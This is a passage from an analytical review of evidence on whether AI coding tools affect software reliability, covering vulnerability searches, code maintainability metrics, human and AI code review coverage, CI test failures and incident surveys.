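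A simplified example shows when a search for flaws is still worthwhile. A million websites use a component with a flaw that nobody knows about. The component's maintainers find the flaw and publish a fix. From then on, each unpatched site has a 0.1% chance per day of being broken into, and half of the remaining unpatched sites update each day. Attackers break into about 1,000 sites on the first day, 500 on the second, 250 on the third and so on, for a total of about 2,000, compared with zero if the flaw had stayed hidden forever.

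But attackers might have found it first. Suppose that the maintainers would then need ten days to notice the attacks and publish a fix. Attackers would break into about 10,000 sites in that time, and into another 2,000 while operators updated. If *p* is the chance that attackers would have found the flaw first, then:

expected break-ins without the maintainers' search = 12,000 × *p*

The search prevents more break-ins than it causes if *p* is above one in six (12,000 × *p* > 2,000). Many flaws probably fell below that threshold when finding one took an expert months. Far fewer do now that a search costs $25, and Pixee argues that there is little point in hiding a flaw that the next AI audit will reveal anyway.

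Faster updates also help. If automatic updates reached 90% of the remaining sites each day instead of half, break-ins after a fix would fall from 2,000 to about 1,100, and the search would be worthwhile whenever *p* was above one in ten. Automatic updates are therefore more valuable than they used to be, although a bad update installed everywhere can cause an outage.

Fixing a flaw permanently lowers the risk from that flaw only. Two days after the PHP2Shell fixes, PHP's developers warned of another flaw that could let attackers run code. It affected only unusual configurations, so they left the fix for the next routine release. If old software contains a limited number of serious flaws, AI searches should eventually find most of them. But if AI-written code adds new ones as quickly as the searches find them, operators will face emergency patches indefinitely.

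### Data that would show the net effect

The balance for a piece of software can be written as simple bookkeeping:

flaws now = flaws a year ago + flaws added − flaws fixed

To estimate the second term, researchers need to know when each vulnerability entered the code and whether AI wrote that code. They could then compare code of the same age, so that AI-written code doesn't look safer just because it is newer. For example, they could take all the code that programmers and agents added to a thousand critical libraries in the first quarter of 2026, and count how many vulnerabilities per accepted change had been found in each group by the first quarter of 2028. Projects would have to record AI use when they accept a change, because the marks in commits are too easy to lose.

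To measure the third term, CVE records would need to include who found each flaw and with what tools, when the fix came out, and how quickly users installed it. Cloud and hosting companies already have much of the installation data. DreamHost, for instance, announced that it had applied the PHP fixes across its whole network. Counts should also weight each flaw by the number of systems exposed, since the two PHP2Shell flaws mattered more than thousands of ordinary ones.

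The hardest number to obtain is how many flaws remain, but auditors could estimate it with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Two teams audit the same library separately and compare their lists. If the first team finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws between them, so about 5 remain. Repeating the audits each year would show whether that number was falling.

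The estimate is reliable only if the teams search in different ways. Two teams using the same model will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, so their estimate of what remains will be too low. Calif and Wiz independently found the same PHP flaws, but because both used GPT-5.6 Sol, the overlap is weak evidence that few others remain. At least one audit should therefore use a different model, or experienced people working without one.

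## Do codebases become harder to maintain after teams adopt AI?

Open-source projects usually have more complex code after they adopt AI tools, but much of the increase comes from having more code. In a controlled experiment from 2024, programmers extending other people's work found AI-assisted code no harder to change, although a newer test with coding agents suggests it is harder. Few studies have tested whether any of this leads to more outages.

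### Why untidy code might fail more often

Maintainability is how easily people can correct a program or adapt it to new needs. It matters for reliability because someone who misunderstands code is more likely to break it. Most studies estimate maintainability by measuring duplication, complexity or churn.

Duplication causes trouble when a programmer fixes a rounding error in one of five currency converters and leaves it in the other four. Complexity makes code harder to read and test. SonarQube, a widely used static analysis program, measures it by adding points for each branch or loop, and extra points when one is inside another. A function with ten independent yes-or-no conditions has up to 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰), and a team will probably test only a few, so some will first occur in production. Churn is harder to interpret, because the replacement code is barely used but may improve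 on a clumsy first draft.

The evidence that these measures predict failures is thin. CodeScene, a code-analysis company, scores files from 1 to 10 by checking for more than 25 code smells. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that linked low scores to more defects and higher maintenance costs. Borg works at CodeScene and took part in that research. A GitClear press page quotes InfoWorld as linking copied code to an increase in defects of anywhere from 15% to 50%.

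Maintainability may affect how long incidents last more than how often they happen. *What Is AI Technical Debt, and How Do You Measure It?*, from the code analytics vendor BlueOptima, reports that the median incident took 65.2 hours to resolve in the least maintainable quarter of code and 1.7 hours in the most maintainable quarter. The gap is so large that other factors probably contribute. For example, a company's least maintainable code is often its oldest, and the people who understood it may have left.

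All of this evidence is correlational. Longer files contain more smells, copied lines and defects because they contain more code, so a study has to compare files of similar length before attributing defects to smells. The link between churn and defects is weaker still. Harding, whose company has done the most to publicise churn as a measure, lists its relationship with defects among the questions he has yet to study.

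### GitClear's reports

*Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024), GitClear's first report on AI, counted a line as churn if a developer pushed it to the shared repository and then reverted or substantially revised it within two weeks. It counted a line as moved if a developer cut it from one place and pasted it unchanged into another file or function, which usually happens when someone reorganises old code for a new use. It counted a line as copied if it appeared in more than one file or function within a single commit. This definition misses lines copied from earlier commits, so it undercounts copying.

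| Share of changed lines | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | 24.8% | 20.5% | 16.9% | 13.4% |
| Copied | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.5% | 11.6% |
| Churn | 3.6% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 7.1% |

The report became known for its forecast that churn in 2024 would be double the 2021 level. Harding and Kloster made the forecast by having an OpenAI model fit a curve to four yearly values. They also reported a correlation of 0.98 between churn and the use of Copilot, but they calculated it from only three years of data and their own assumptions about how many developers used Copilot in each year. Most pairs of quantities that rose in all three years would correlate strongly.

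The table gives reason to doubt that AI explains the whole trend. Moved code fell by about 17% in 2022, as fast as in 2023, although Harding and Kloster assumed that only 5% to 10% of developers used Copilot in 2022. Changes in GitClear's mix of customers and well-known open-source projects, in company budgets or in popular programming tools could also shift the yearly figures. A trend over calendar years cannot separate these causes from AI.

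The share of changes that are moved code can also fall when a team reorganises as much code as before but changes more lines overall. Suppose a team moves 250 of the 1,000 lines it changes in a month, or 25%. If it later changes 2,500 lines a month and still moves 250, the share drops to 10%. GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* reports a similar decline, from 25% of changes in 2021 to below 10% by the 2025 report.

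GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the data to 211 million changed lines and found that copied lines outnumbered moved ones for the first time. GitClear promoted the report by citing fourfold growth in cloning, while InfoWorld wrote that duplicated blocks had become eight times as frequent. GitClear also reported in its summary that churn increased in 2024, but did not say there whether it had doubled as forecast.

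In January 2026, Harding used a more direct method. He compared heavy AI users with non-users, using data from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code that covered 2,172 developer-weeks (a developer-week is one developer's work in one week). The heavier users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code, meaning substantive changes that last. Regular users, the second-heaviest group, also had 9.4 times as much churn as non-users, with 87 lines a week compared to 9.

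Harding warns that most of the gap in output comes from who the heavy users are. They tend to be senior engineers, to work at startups and to use AI most in their busiest weeks. When he compared regular users with their own work a year earlier, output had risen only about 25%. The ninefold figure for churn comes from comparing different people, so the same differences probably inflate it.

Even so, regular users churned more than twice as much code per unit of output as non-users. They produced 4.2 times as much as non-users and copied 4.1 times as many lines, so their copying was in proportion to their output. One innocent explanation for the higher churn is that regular users also committed about five times as often. A programmer who works alone may rewrite a function three times before committing it, and GitClear's data would include only the last version. If an agent commits each attempt,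 the discarded drafts count as churn.

GitClear's latest analysis covers 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev, duplication, now defined as five or more consecutive repeated lines, was 81% higher than before AI, and moved code was 70% lower. Changes to code that nobody had touched for more than a year fell by 74% from 2023, and error masking rose by 47%. Harding was encouraged that duplication had not increased as much and that churn had risen only somewhat. He was more surprised that the decline was broad enough to include neglect of old code. For shared infrastructure, that neglect may matter more than duplication, since the PHP flaws of 2026 were in code that had been in use for years. But this measure has the same weakness as the others, because work on old code can shrink as a proportion of all changes when much more new code is written.

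### Projects before and after adoption

Difference-in-differences gives a better estimate of AI's own effect, because the comparison projects go through the same calendar years. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The paper matches 806 GitHub projects that have Cursor configuration files with similar projects that have none. In the first month after adoption, the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. SonarQube warnings rose by 30% and complexity by 42%, and those increases lasted.

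Both figures are totals for a whole project. If a project with 10,000 lines and 200 warnings grows to 13,000 lines of the same quality, it will have 260 warnings, which is 30% more but still 20 per thousand lines. The researchers adjusted for project size, among other factors, but still attribute much of the rise in warnings to growth.

They then fitted a second model that follows size and quality together from month to month. In this model, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings. The results suggest that it made code about 9% more complex than its size would predict, well short of 42%.

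An appendix to the study gives further reason to doubt the larger figures. In it, the researchers use another version of difference-in-differences, which estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters and then averages the results. They estimated slightly fewer warnings and slightly less complexity after adoption, though neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. The 95% range for complexity runs from a 23% fall to a 20% rise, so a 42% rise is well outside it. The researchers suspect that the monthly groups were too small for this method, and they advise caution about all their results on quality.

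Agarwal and colleagues applied the main method to agents that open their own pull requests and found that warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. These figures are also project totals, adjusted for size and other factors, and the study has no second model to separate out the effect of growth. The table gives the results for projects that had already used an AI code editor and for those that had not.

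| Comparison | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, main method | +30% | +42% |
| Cursor, second model with size tracked | No clear effect | +9% |
| Cursor, method by monthly group | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Agents, no earlier AI editor | +18% | +35% |
| Agents, earlier AI editor | +19% (could be chance) | +43% |

In projects that already used an AI editor, code complexity rose by 43% after they adopted agents, while the number of lines added each month did not measurably increase. These projects appear to offer the best evidence that agents make code more complex regardless of volume, but the AI editors may have started the increase before the agents arrived, since the code was already unusually complex two months before the first agent pull request. The researchers also had only 73 comparison projects for 117 adopters. Working practices seem to matter too. *A Few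 Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that complexity rose about twice as much in projects without committed instructions for AI tools as in those with them.

The effect on reliability depends on the kind of warning as well as the number. He, Miller and colleagues sorted a sample of new warnings in the Cursor projects into 20 categories. The total rose from about 132 per project per month before adoption to 244 after, and four categories concerned with naming, tidiness, complexity and style accounted for 60% of the increase. The five categories closest to production failures are logic errors, error handling, security, concurrency (parts of a program running at the same time) and resource management. Together, these rose only from about 23 to 26 a month, and concurrency warnings fell. This was a convenience sample with no comparison group, but it suggests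 that any increase in dangerous faults is much smaller than the 30% figure.

Growth alone can still harm users, because twice as much code of the same quality probably contains about twice as many defects. The totals are therefore better for judging what happens to a project that adopts AI, although the size-adjusted figures are better for judging the AI's code. It is hard to generalize from either to critical infrastructure, because the median Cursor project had 51 stars and three contributors.

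### Signs closer to actual faults

*From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) looked at bug fixes and failed tests instead of SonarQube scores. It used chat logs saved in open-source projects to date the first use of assistants such as Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code, and compared 608 projects before and after that date. Automated checks failed about as often after adoption (27.4% of the time) as before (29.1%). Bug fixes grew from 9.6% to 16.9% of commits, but mainly because other commits became rarer.

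The only measure that clearly got worse was the average time maintainers took to resolve issues (bug reports and requests from users), which rose from 10.5 to 29.4 days. This could mean the code had become harder to repair. But average monthly commits also fell, from 19.2 to 7.7, so many maintainers may just have been losing interest. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because the study had no comparison group of projects without AI.

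Most of the projects in the sample were less than two years old and had few contributors, so slow-growing problems had little time to appear. The researchers repeated the analysis on 114 larger projects, with an average age of three and a half years, and found broadly the same pattern. These results are some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but only weak evidence about whether quality declines gradually.

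### When someone else has to change the code

The most direct way to measure maintainability is to time a new person changing the code. Borg and colleagues did this in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned the finished versions to new participants, who had to extend them without AI.

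The new participants took about as long to work on AI-assisted code as on the rest, and the quality of their own work did not differ significantly. Any benefit or harm was probably small. Because nobody chose which version to work on, the result is more convincing than a comparison of existing projects. But each version had only one new feature by one author, so the experiment could not detect problems that build up over dozens of changes. The participants also used assistants that suggested code or answered questions, while an agent might now write the whole feature.

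*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), a newer study, used agents as the later maintainers. Agents were given a task that built on an earlier change to the same project. A person had written the earlier change in some runs, and an agent had written it in others.

Across four benchmarks and four leading models, the agents more often did worse when they built on agent code, though the size of the effect varied by model and kind of task.

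Standard maintainability scores explained little of the difference. The clearest sign in the code was "subtle behavioral drift", meaning the agent's version behaved slightly differently from the human one. If that finding holds up, a project could become harder to build on even while its SonarQube scores stay steady. The test covered only two consecutive changes, and no human programmers built on the agents' work.

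In real projects, people still do most of that work. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people made almost nine in ten of the later commits that modified agents' code. It also found that agents' code can appear to last longer than human code or not as long, depending on how researchers track and weight lines and which time window they choose. Results also varied between projects. In one project, people or agents later modified 17% of the lines that an agent had written under human supervision and 93% of the human lines. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%. Kraishan's finding that agents' changes needed no more follow-up work per line than human changes may therefore not hold for other projects or other ways of counting.

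### Connecting these measures to failures

Duplication would be the easiest to test. Whenever faulty code causes an incident, an engineer could search for other copies of it, note whether they contain the same fault, and record whether any later cause another incident. Within a year or two, a large company would know how many of its incidents came from unfixed copies, and how many of those copies AI had written.

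Testing complexity requires a comparison. For each incident, researchers could take the file at fault as it stood a month earlier and compare it with files of the same length, age and traffic that did not fail. They would then know how much complexity adds to the risk. Suppose, for example, that each doubling of complexity raises the number of incidents by 50%. If complexity rises to *c* times its old level, then:

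incidents after ÷ incidents before = 1.5^(log₂ *c*)

Incidents would increase by about 23% with the 42% rise from the main Cursor estimate, and by about 5% with the 9% rise that remains after accounting for size. The smaller increase would be very hard to detect directly. If 5% of changes normally fail, detecting a rise to 5.25% would take about 120,000 changes in each group, by the same sample-size formula as before.

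Churn is harder to test because it overlaps with what it is supposed to predict. A developer who repairs a bug within two weeks of writing it creates churn by GitClear's definition. Harding proposes comparing developers' churn with the share of time they spend fixing bugs, but the two would rise together even if churn predicted nothing. Researchers could avoid this by measuring churn in one quarter and production incidents in the next, and by leaving out drafts that never reached production.

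Researchers could also extend Borg and colleagues' experiment to cover failures. Programmers and current agents would each start from the same application and make ten successive changes, with a new person or a fresh agent making each one. The researchers would then run the finished versions under heavy traffic, with slow disks and missing services, and count how often each one failed or returned wrong answers. Counting wrong answers would also reveal error masking.

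## Do reviewers and tests still catch the faults?

People comment on a smaller share of changes than they did before coding agents, and AI reviewers now do much of the checking. The best AI reviewers find most known bugs in open-source code, but a smaller share of those in large private codebases like the ones behind cloud services. At the one company where researchers have followed this shift closely, developers did not undo a larger share of their changes, but that measure would miss many of the faults that matter most for shared infrastructure.

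### A company that doubled its output

The company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers in June 2025 to double their merged PRs within a year. The researchers followed 802 of its developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit its engineers' AI use, and by the end of that period it labelled about 90% of its PRs as AI-written.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
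| PRs per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| PRs that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| PRs on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| PRs that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many PRs, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the number of PRs per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three PRs a month, but approved twice as many as before without commenting. The percentages in the table understate the increase in unreviewed PRs because the total also grew. For every 100 PRs the company used to produce, about 11 had no human review. It later produced 310 in the same time, and about 99 of them had no human review.

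Careful review also became slower. Among PRs that received written comments from a person, the slowest tenth used to take at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered only because more PRs were completed without such comments.

He and colleagues reasoned that if weaker review had let many more bad changes through, developers would have undone or repaired more of them. But reverts fell slightly as a share of all PRs. In the week after merging an AI-labelled PR, an author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other PRs. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so these authors seem to have been busier in general. The researchers concluded that quality had not suddenly dropped, which is a fair reading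 because a doubling of obvious faults would probably have shown up in one of these measures.

### What reverts miss

The revert share can stay flat while users experience more failures. At this company, reverts per developer rose, and the revert share fell only because PRs rose faster. Reverts also come later than the changes they undo, so in a growing company this month's reverts belong to an earlier, smaller batch of PRs. Dividing them by this month's PRs makes the share look slightly better than it is.

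Developers may also repair a faulty change instead of undoing it, especially when an agent can write the repair in minutes. Bug-fix PRs per developer rose to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all PRs. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired new AI-written code or old defects that nobody had found time to fix. Their check on follow-up fixes counted only those by the same author, in the same repository, within two weeks, so it missed later repairs and those made by colleagues.

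The researchers had no incident records either. If a latent defect like the two-second wait brought the service down months later, an engineer might end the outage by changing a setting on the live system, without reverting the code. Surveys such as Undo's cover incidents, but they cannot link an incident to how someone reviewed the change that caused it.

Slow decay is even harder to see in reverts. Developers have little reason to revert a codebase's fifth currency converter, because it works. They also have to notice a problem before they can undo it, so a team that reads less of its own code may revert fewer changes even if the code is no better.

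### Review in other projects

Reviewers outside this company are also spreading their attention over more code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which proposes oral examinations for the people responsible for AI-written research code, includes review data from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on PRs with signs of AI use. They had fallen to 46% on the other PRs, although people still reviewed about 80% of them, as before. A project that tracked only whether someone had reviewed each change would have seen no decline on these PRs.

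People now comment less per line of code, but reviewers may not be making less effort. Regular contributors in these projects submitted a median of 183% more code than in early 2024. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before on 2.83 times as much code, comments per line would fall to 35% of their old level, close to what happened. The comparison is rough because one figure describes the median contributor and the other pools all PRs. AI reviewers may also have raised some points first, leaving people less to say.

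Human review was least common for pull requests (PRs) from the 42 accounts that used automation to submit them in bulk, each with at least 300 merged in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of the PRs from such accounts in early 2024, and that share has since dropped below 30% at its lowest.

However, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of agents' merged PRs in public projects with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for PRs by people. Maintainers seem to have trusted agents too much at first and then treated their work like anyone else's. But the result depends on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' PRs, that developer was the only person who examined the change. If that developer counts as the author, the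 rate of independent review for agents' PRs is below the human rate instead of above it.

When people do review AI-written code, they may read it more closely. At He and colleagues' company, AI-labelled PRs drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. The main weakness in review is therefore probably the growing number of changes that nobody reads closely.

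### Failing tests on the main branch

Automated tests are the other check meant to stop faulty changes from reaching production. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) covers 28.7 million workflows from September 2025. A workflow is one automated run of steps such as building and testing the code. Developers usually work on a change in a separate copy of the code, called a feature branch, then merge it into the main branch. The median team ran 15% more workflows on feature branches than a year earlier but 7% fewer on the main branch. Only the top 5% of teams had substantial growth on both.

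Runs on the main branch also failed more often. Their success rate was 70.8%, the lowest in over five years and down from the mid-80s in 2023 and 2024. In July, CircleCI (2026) reported a partial recovery to 76.7%.

A failed test stops a fault before it reaches users, but tests never catch every fault. Suppose that every failed run reflects a broken change and that tests catch nine in ten broken changes. If 15 of 100 changes fail their tests, about 1.7 other broken changes pass. If 29 fail, about 3.2 others pass, so the number of faults reaching users nearly doubles even though the tests still catch the same share.

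The real increase could be smaller. Tests also fail because two correct changes conflict or because the test itself is unreliable, and conflicts become more common as teams work faster. CircleCI, which sells tools for automated testing, attributes the decline to AI, but it compared one year with another and did not separate AI-written changes from the rest.

### Slow release as a filter

Much of the extra code written with AI never reaches users, or reaches them late. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared AI users with similar developers, using records of AI use and the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. According to MIT Sloan, the extra coding led to only 50% more projects and 30%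 more releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps that still need people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that AI is a poor stand-in for the human part of the work. The standard formula for combining two inputs shows how restrictive this is. If both count equally, then:

output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If AI effort rises from 1 to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by just 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows how nearly three times as much code can produce about a quarter more finished software.

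This bottleneck may help reliability. If developers try ten ideas with an agent and abandon eight, the faults in those eight harm nobody. Reviewers can also turn work away. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, they were more likely to defer or reject an AI-written PR when nobody explained its purpose or took responsibility for it. Delay also gives people time to find mistakes.

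The filter works only if it removes changes. If teams instead pack more changes into each release, failures can become more common. With 180% more commits and 30% more releases, each release contains about 2.15 times as many commits. Suppose a release used to contain 20 commits, each with a 0.5% chance of breaking something. About 9.5% of releases would fail. With 43 commits per release, 19.4% would fail, and because there are also 30% more releases, the number of failed releases would be about 2.6 times as high. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since agents often split the same work into more commits. Nobody has measured how much of the gap between commit growth and release growth comes from abandoned work and how much from larger releases.

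A company can also deliberately weaken its checks. Late in the period studied, the company in He and colleagues' study began sending PRs through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the wait for many of them. The company measured its target in merged PRs, so managers had little reason to slow merging. As output doubled, the share of PRs that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, so most of the extra PRs were merged.

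### How many bugs AI reviewers find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging. Each AI reviewer received the original change without being told that it contained a bug. The reviewer was credited with catching the bug if a panel of three other AI models judged that one of its first five comments identified it.

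The best reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The 64.2% figure is the most encouraging for reliability, because the missed bugs had all passed human review and reached the main code. Opus 5 averaged 71.9%, up from 47.7% for the February model, Opus 4.6, and each review cost about $3. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells the Copilot tool they used to run the models.

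Other benchmarks give lower figures. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026) found that AI review tools identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The age of the models could explain most of that gap. The results in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, November 2026) are harder to explain. The strongest systems detected only about a third of 584 known defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%. The two teams used different collections of bugs and different review agents, so it is not yet safe to generalise that AI review catches most bugs.

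Even the higher figure drops in private code. When Yang and colleagues repeated their test on 800 changes from two very large codebases at one company, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in open source, a difference that accounted for about a fifth of the drop. Models may also have seen some of the open-source fixes during training, which would inflate their scores on the public test. The private result is the better guide for cloud services.

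Some bugs, like the two-second wait, are not visible in the changed lines. The edit replaces one valid number with another, so a reviewer has to know how slow the disks can get to see the danger. An AI reviewer could sometimes find this out by running the service with slow disks, but the ones Yang and colleagues observed spent only 8% of their steps running code. They opened the right file 95.6% of the time but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2% of reviews.

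The models also relied too heavily on descriptions of the code. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the description and a code comment both stated the intended behavior. The code did something else, but every model approved the change. Agents usually write a confident description for each PR, so this weakness could matter more for AI-written changes than for the mostly human-written ones in the test.

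AI reviewers also do worse on large PRs. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) checked whether developers acted on AI tools' suggestions in about 500,000 merged PRs. The tools' combined score for accuracy and coverage was nearly 28 points lower on PRs of 1,000 lines or more than on those of up to 50, mainly because the tools missed more of the issues that developers went on to fix. Agents that write long PRs therefore make review harder for AI tools as well as for people.

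False alarms limit the benefit too. Even with the most precise tool, developers ignored about a quarter of the suggestions, and *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models frequently judge correct code to be wrong. Developers who have seen many false warnings may start dismissing new ones without reading them. In more than half of the PRs that Zhang and colleagues collected, no person took any visible action after the AI review. The developer may have read the review and disagreed, or may never have opened it.

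### Models checking their own work

An AI reviewer adds little if it has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) asked models to modernise old code and then judge whether their new version still behaved the same way. The new version behaved differently in 262 cases, and the model approved its own mistake in 83 of them (31.7%). Five of the ten models missed almost none of their own mistakes, while the other five missed between 20% and 100%. How often a model made mistakes did not predict how well it recognised them, so a company has to test separately whether its chosen model recognises its own mistakes.

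Adding a second model to a review may catch more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4. The improvement may therefore come mostly from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The experiment was small, and only a third of the material was code.

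Tests have the same weakness when the model that wrote the code also writes them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which tests generated by language models reproduced the models' own patterns of error. An agent that assumes the disks will respond within two seconds will naturally write a test in which they do. The test passes, which gives a reviewer one more reason to approve the change.

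### Can automated review replace people?

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their open-source test. This figure depends on the test's design, which included equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and bugs that they had missed. The AI reviewer caught 64.2% of the missed bugs, so the combined result is the average of 100% and 64.2%. In a team whose reviewers approve most changes without comment, people would catch far fewer than half of the bugs.

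A rough calculation shows how automated review could have kept the revert rate flat at He and colleagues' company. Assume that a reviewer who writes comments catches half of the defects in a PR, that an AI reviewer independently catches half, and that approval without comments catches none. Together, the two would catch about 27% of defects at the company's original rates of review and about 48% at the later rates, because AI review reached many more PRs. If changes were as likely to be faulty as before, each merged change would be safer. But with 3.1 times as many changes, about 2.2 times as many defects would still get through.

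The calculation treats all defects alike, but people and AI reviewers are good at catching different kinds. In Yang and colleagues' data, AI reviewers did better on severe bugs, and people did better on maintainability problems, which accumulate slowly and rarely cause a revert. They also cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved no time. Giving a tired reviewer an AI report is therefore not equivalent to adding a second reviewer.

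Yang and colleagues conclude that AI can review alone only when a change is narrow and its failure would do little harm. Their results support that limit for now, but the models improved so much between February and July that it may not last long.

### What would settle the question

A company that already approves some changes on AI review alone could randomly assign half of them to human review as well, then count the incidents each group causes over the next year. If 1% of changes cause an incident after AI review alone and 0.5% do when a person also reads them, the company would need about 4,700 changes in each group, by the earlier sample-size formula. The company in He and colleagues' study averaged about 7,000 PRs a month, so it could have enrolled enough changes within a few months. The company would have to trace each incident to the change that caused it, and whoever does this should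 not know which group the change was in.

A faster test would use past incidents. Engineers could recreate the faulty changes behind a few hundred real outages, mix them with correct changes, and send them all through the normal review process with deployment switched off. The company would learn how many faults its tests, AI reviewers and human reviewers each catch, and how many all three miss. Reviewers should not know when the test is running, or they will read more carefully than usual.

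Researchers could test whether models overlook their own kind of mistake by collecting real faults from two models' code and having each model review both sets. Suppose model A finds 60% of its own faults and 70% of model B's, while B finds 60% of its own and 70% of A's. The two are then equally good reviewers, but each misses more of its own faults, so each should check the other's code. If A instead finds 70% of both sets and B finds 60% of both, A is the better reviewer and should check all the code, including its own.

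## Do teams that use more AI have more production failures?

Teams that use more AI probably do have more production failures, partly because they make more changes. In Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), teams had 58% more incidents a month when their AI use was highest than when it was lowest, and the rise is larger in the company's newer data. DORA's surveys also associate AI use with less stable software. But none of this evidence separates the effect of AI from everything else that changed at these companies. The most quoted figure, a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request (PR), also conflicts with other figures in the same report.

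### Asking leaders whether they have had an incident

The weakest evidence comes from surveys of leaders on whether AI-written code has caused an incident. In Undo's survey, 81% of leaders reported such an incident within six months, and 80% did so within a year in a survey of 400 executives.

These two results look alike but imply different rates. If incidents happen at random and the average company has *m* of them in a period, then:

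share of companies with at least one = 1 − e^(−*m*)

*m* must be about 1.7 for 81% of companies to have at least one incident in six months, which is 3.3 a year. It must be about 1.6 for 80% to have at least one in a year. The first survey implies about twice as many incidents a year as the second. Neither estimate is reliable, because companies differ greatly in size, and a company with 100 AI-linked incidents gives the same "yes" as a company with one.

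Leaders would also answer "yes" if AI had made their software more reliable. Suppose a company has 20 incidents in six months, AI writes half of its code, and AI-written code causes half as many incidents per line as human code. AI-written code would cause about 7 of the 20 incidents. Such a company would have about a 1 in 800 chance of going six months without an AI-linked incident, so nearly every leader of such a company would report one.

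New Relic asked leaders whether production incidents had increased, and 78% said they had. This is a better question because it concerns a trend, but a leader whose company ships twice as much software could truthfully say yes even if each code change were safer than before.

### DORA's surveys

DORA surveys many more people and asks about rates instead of single events. Respondents answer for the main application or service they work on. They estimate, for example, what percentage of its changes degrade service for users. They also describe how much they use AI. DORA then checks whether people who report more AI use also report more failures.

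In 2024 DORA surveyed about 3,000 people and found that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 7.2% lower stability, according to TechTarget. Stability here is a score built from survey answers, so the 7.2% can't be converted into a number of outages. The result surprised many readers because respondents also said that AI made them more productive. The industry analyst firm RedMonk called the findings somewhat paradoxical, since AI use was also associated with lower throughput.

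The next survey had nearly 5,000 respondents (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). This time, people who used more AI reported higher throughput but still reported more instability. Harvey told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

DORA measured the 2025 effect on a different scale, so its results don't show whether the problem grew or shrank between the two surveys. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) ranks AI's estimated effects on ten outcomes, with instability second behind individual effectiveness. All ten effects fall between −0.05 and 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how much teams ordinarily differ). An effect of 0.1, for example, would move an average team from the 50th percentile of instability to about the 54th. AI use would then explain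 only about 1% of the differences in instability between teams, so a team's other habits could matter much more.

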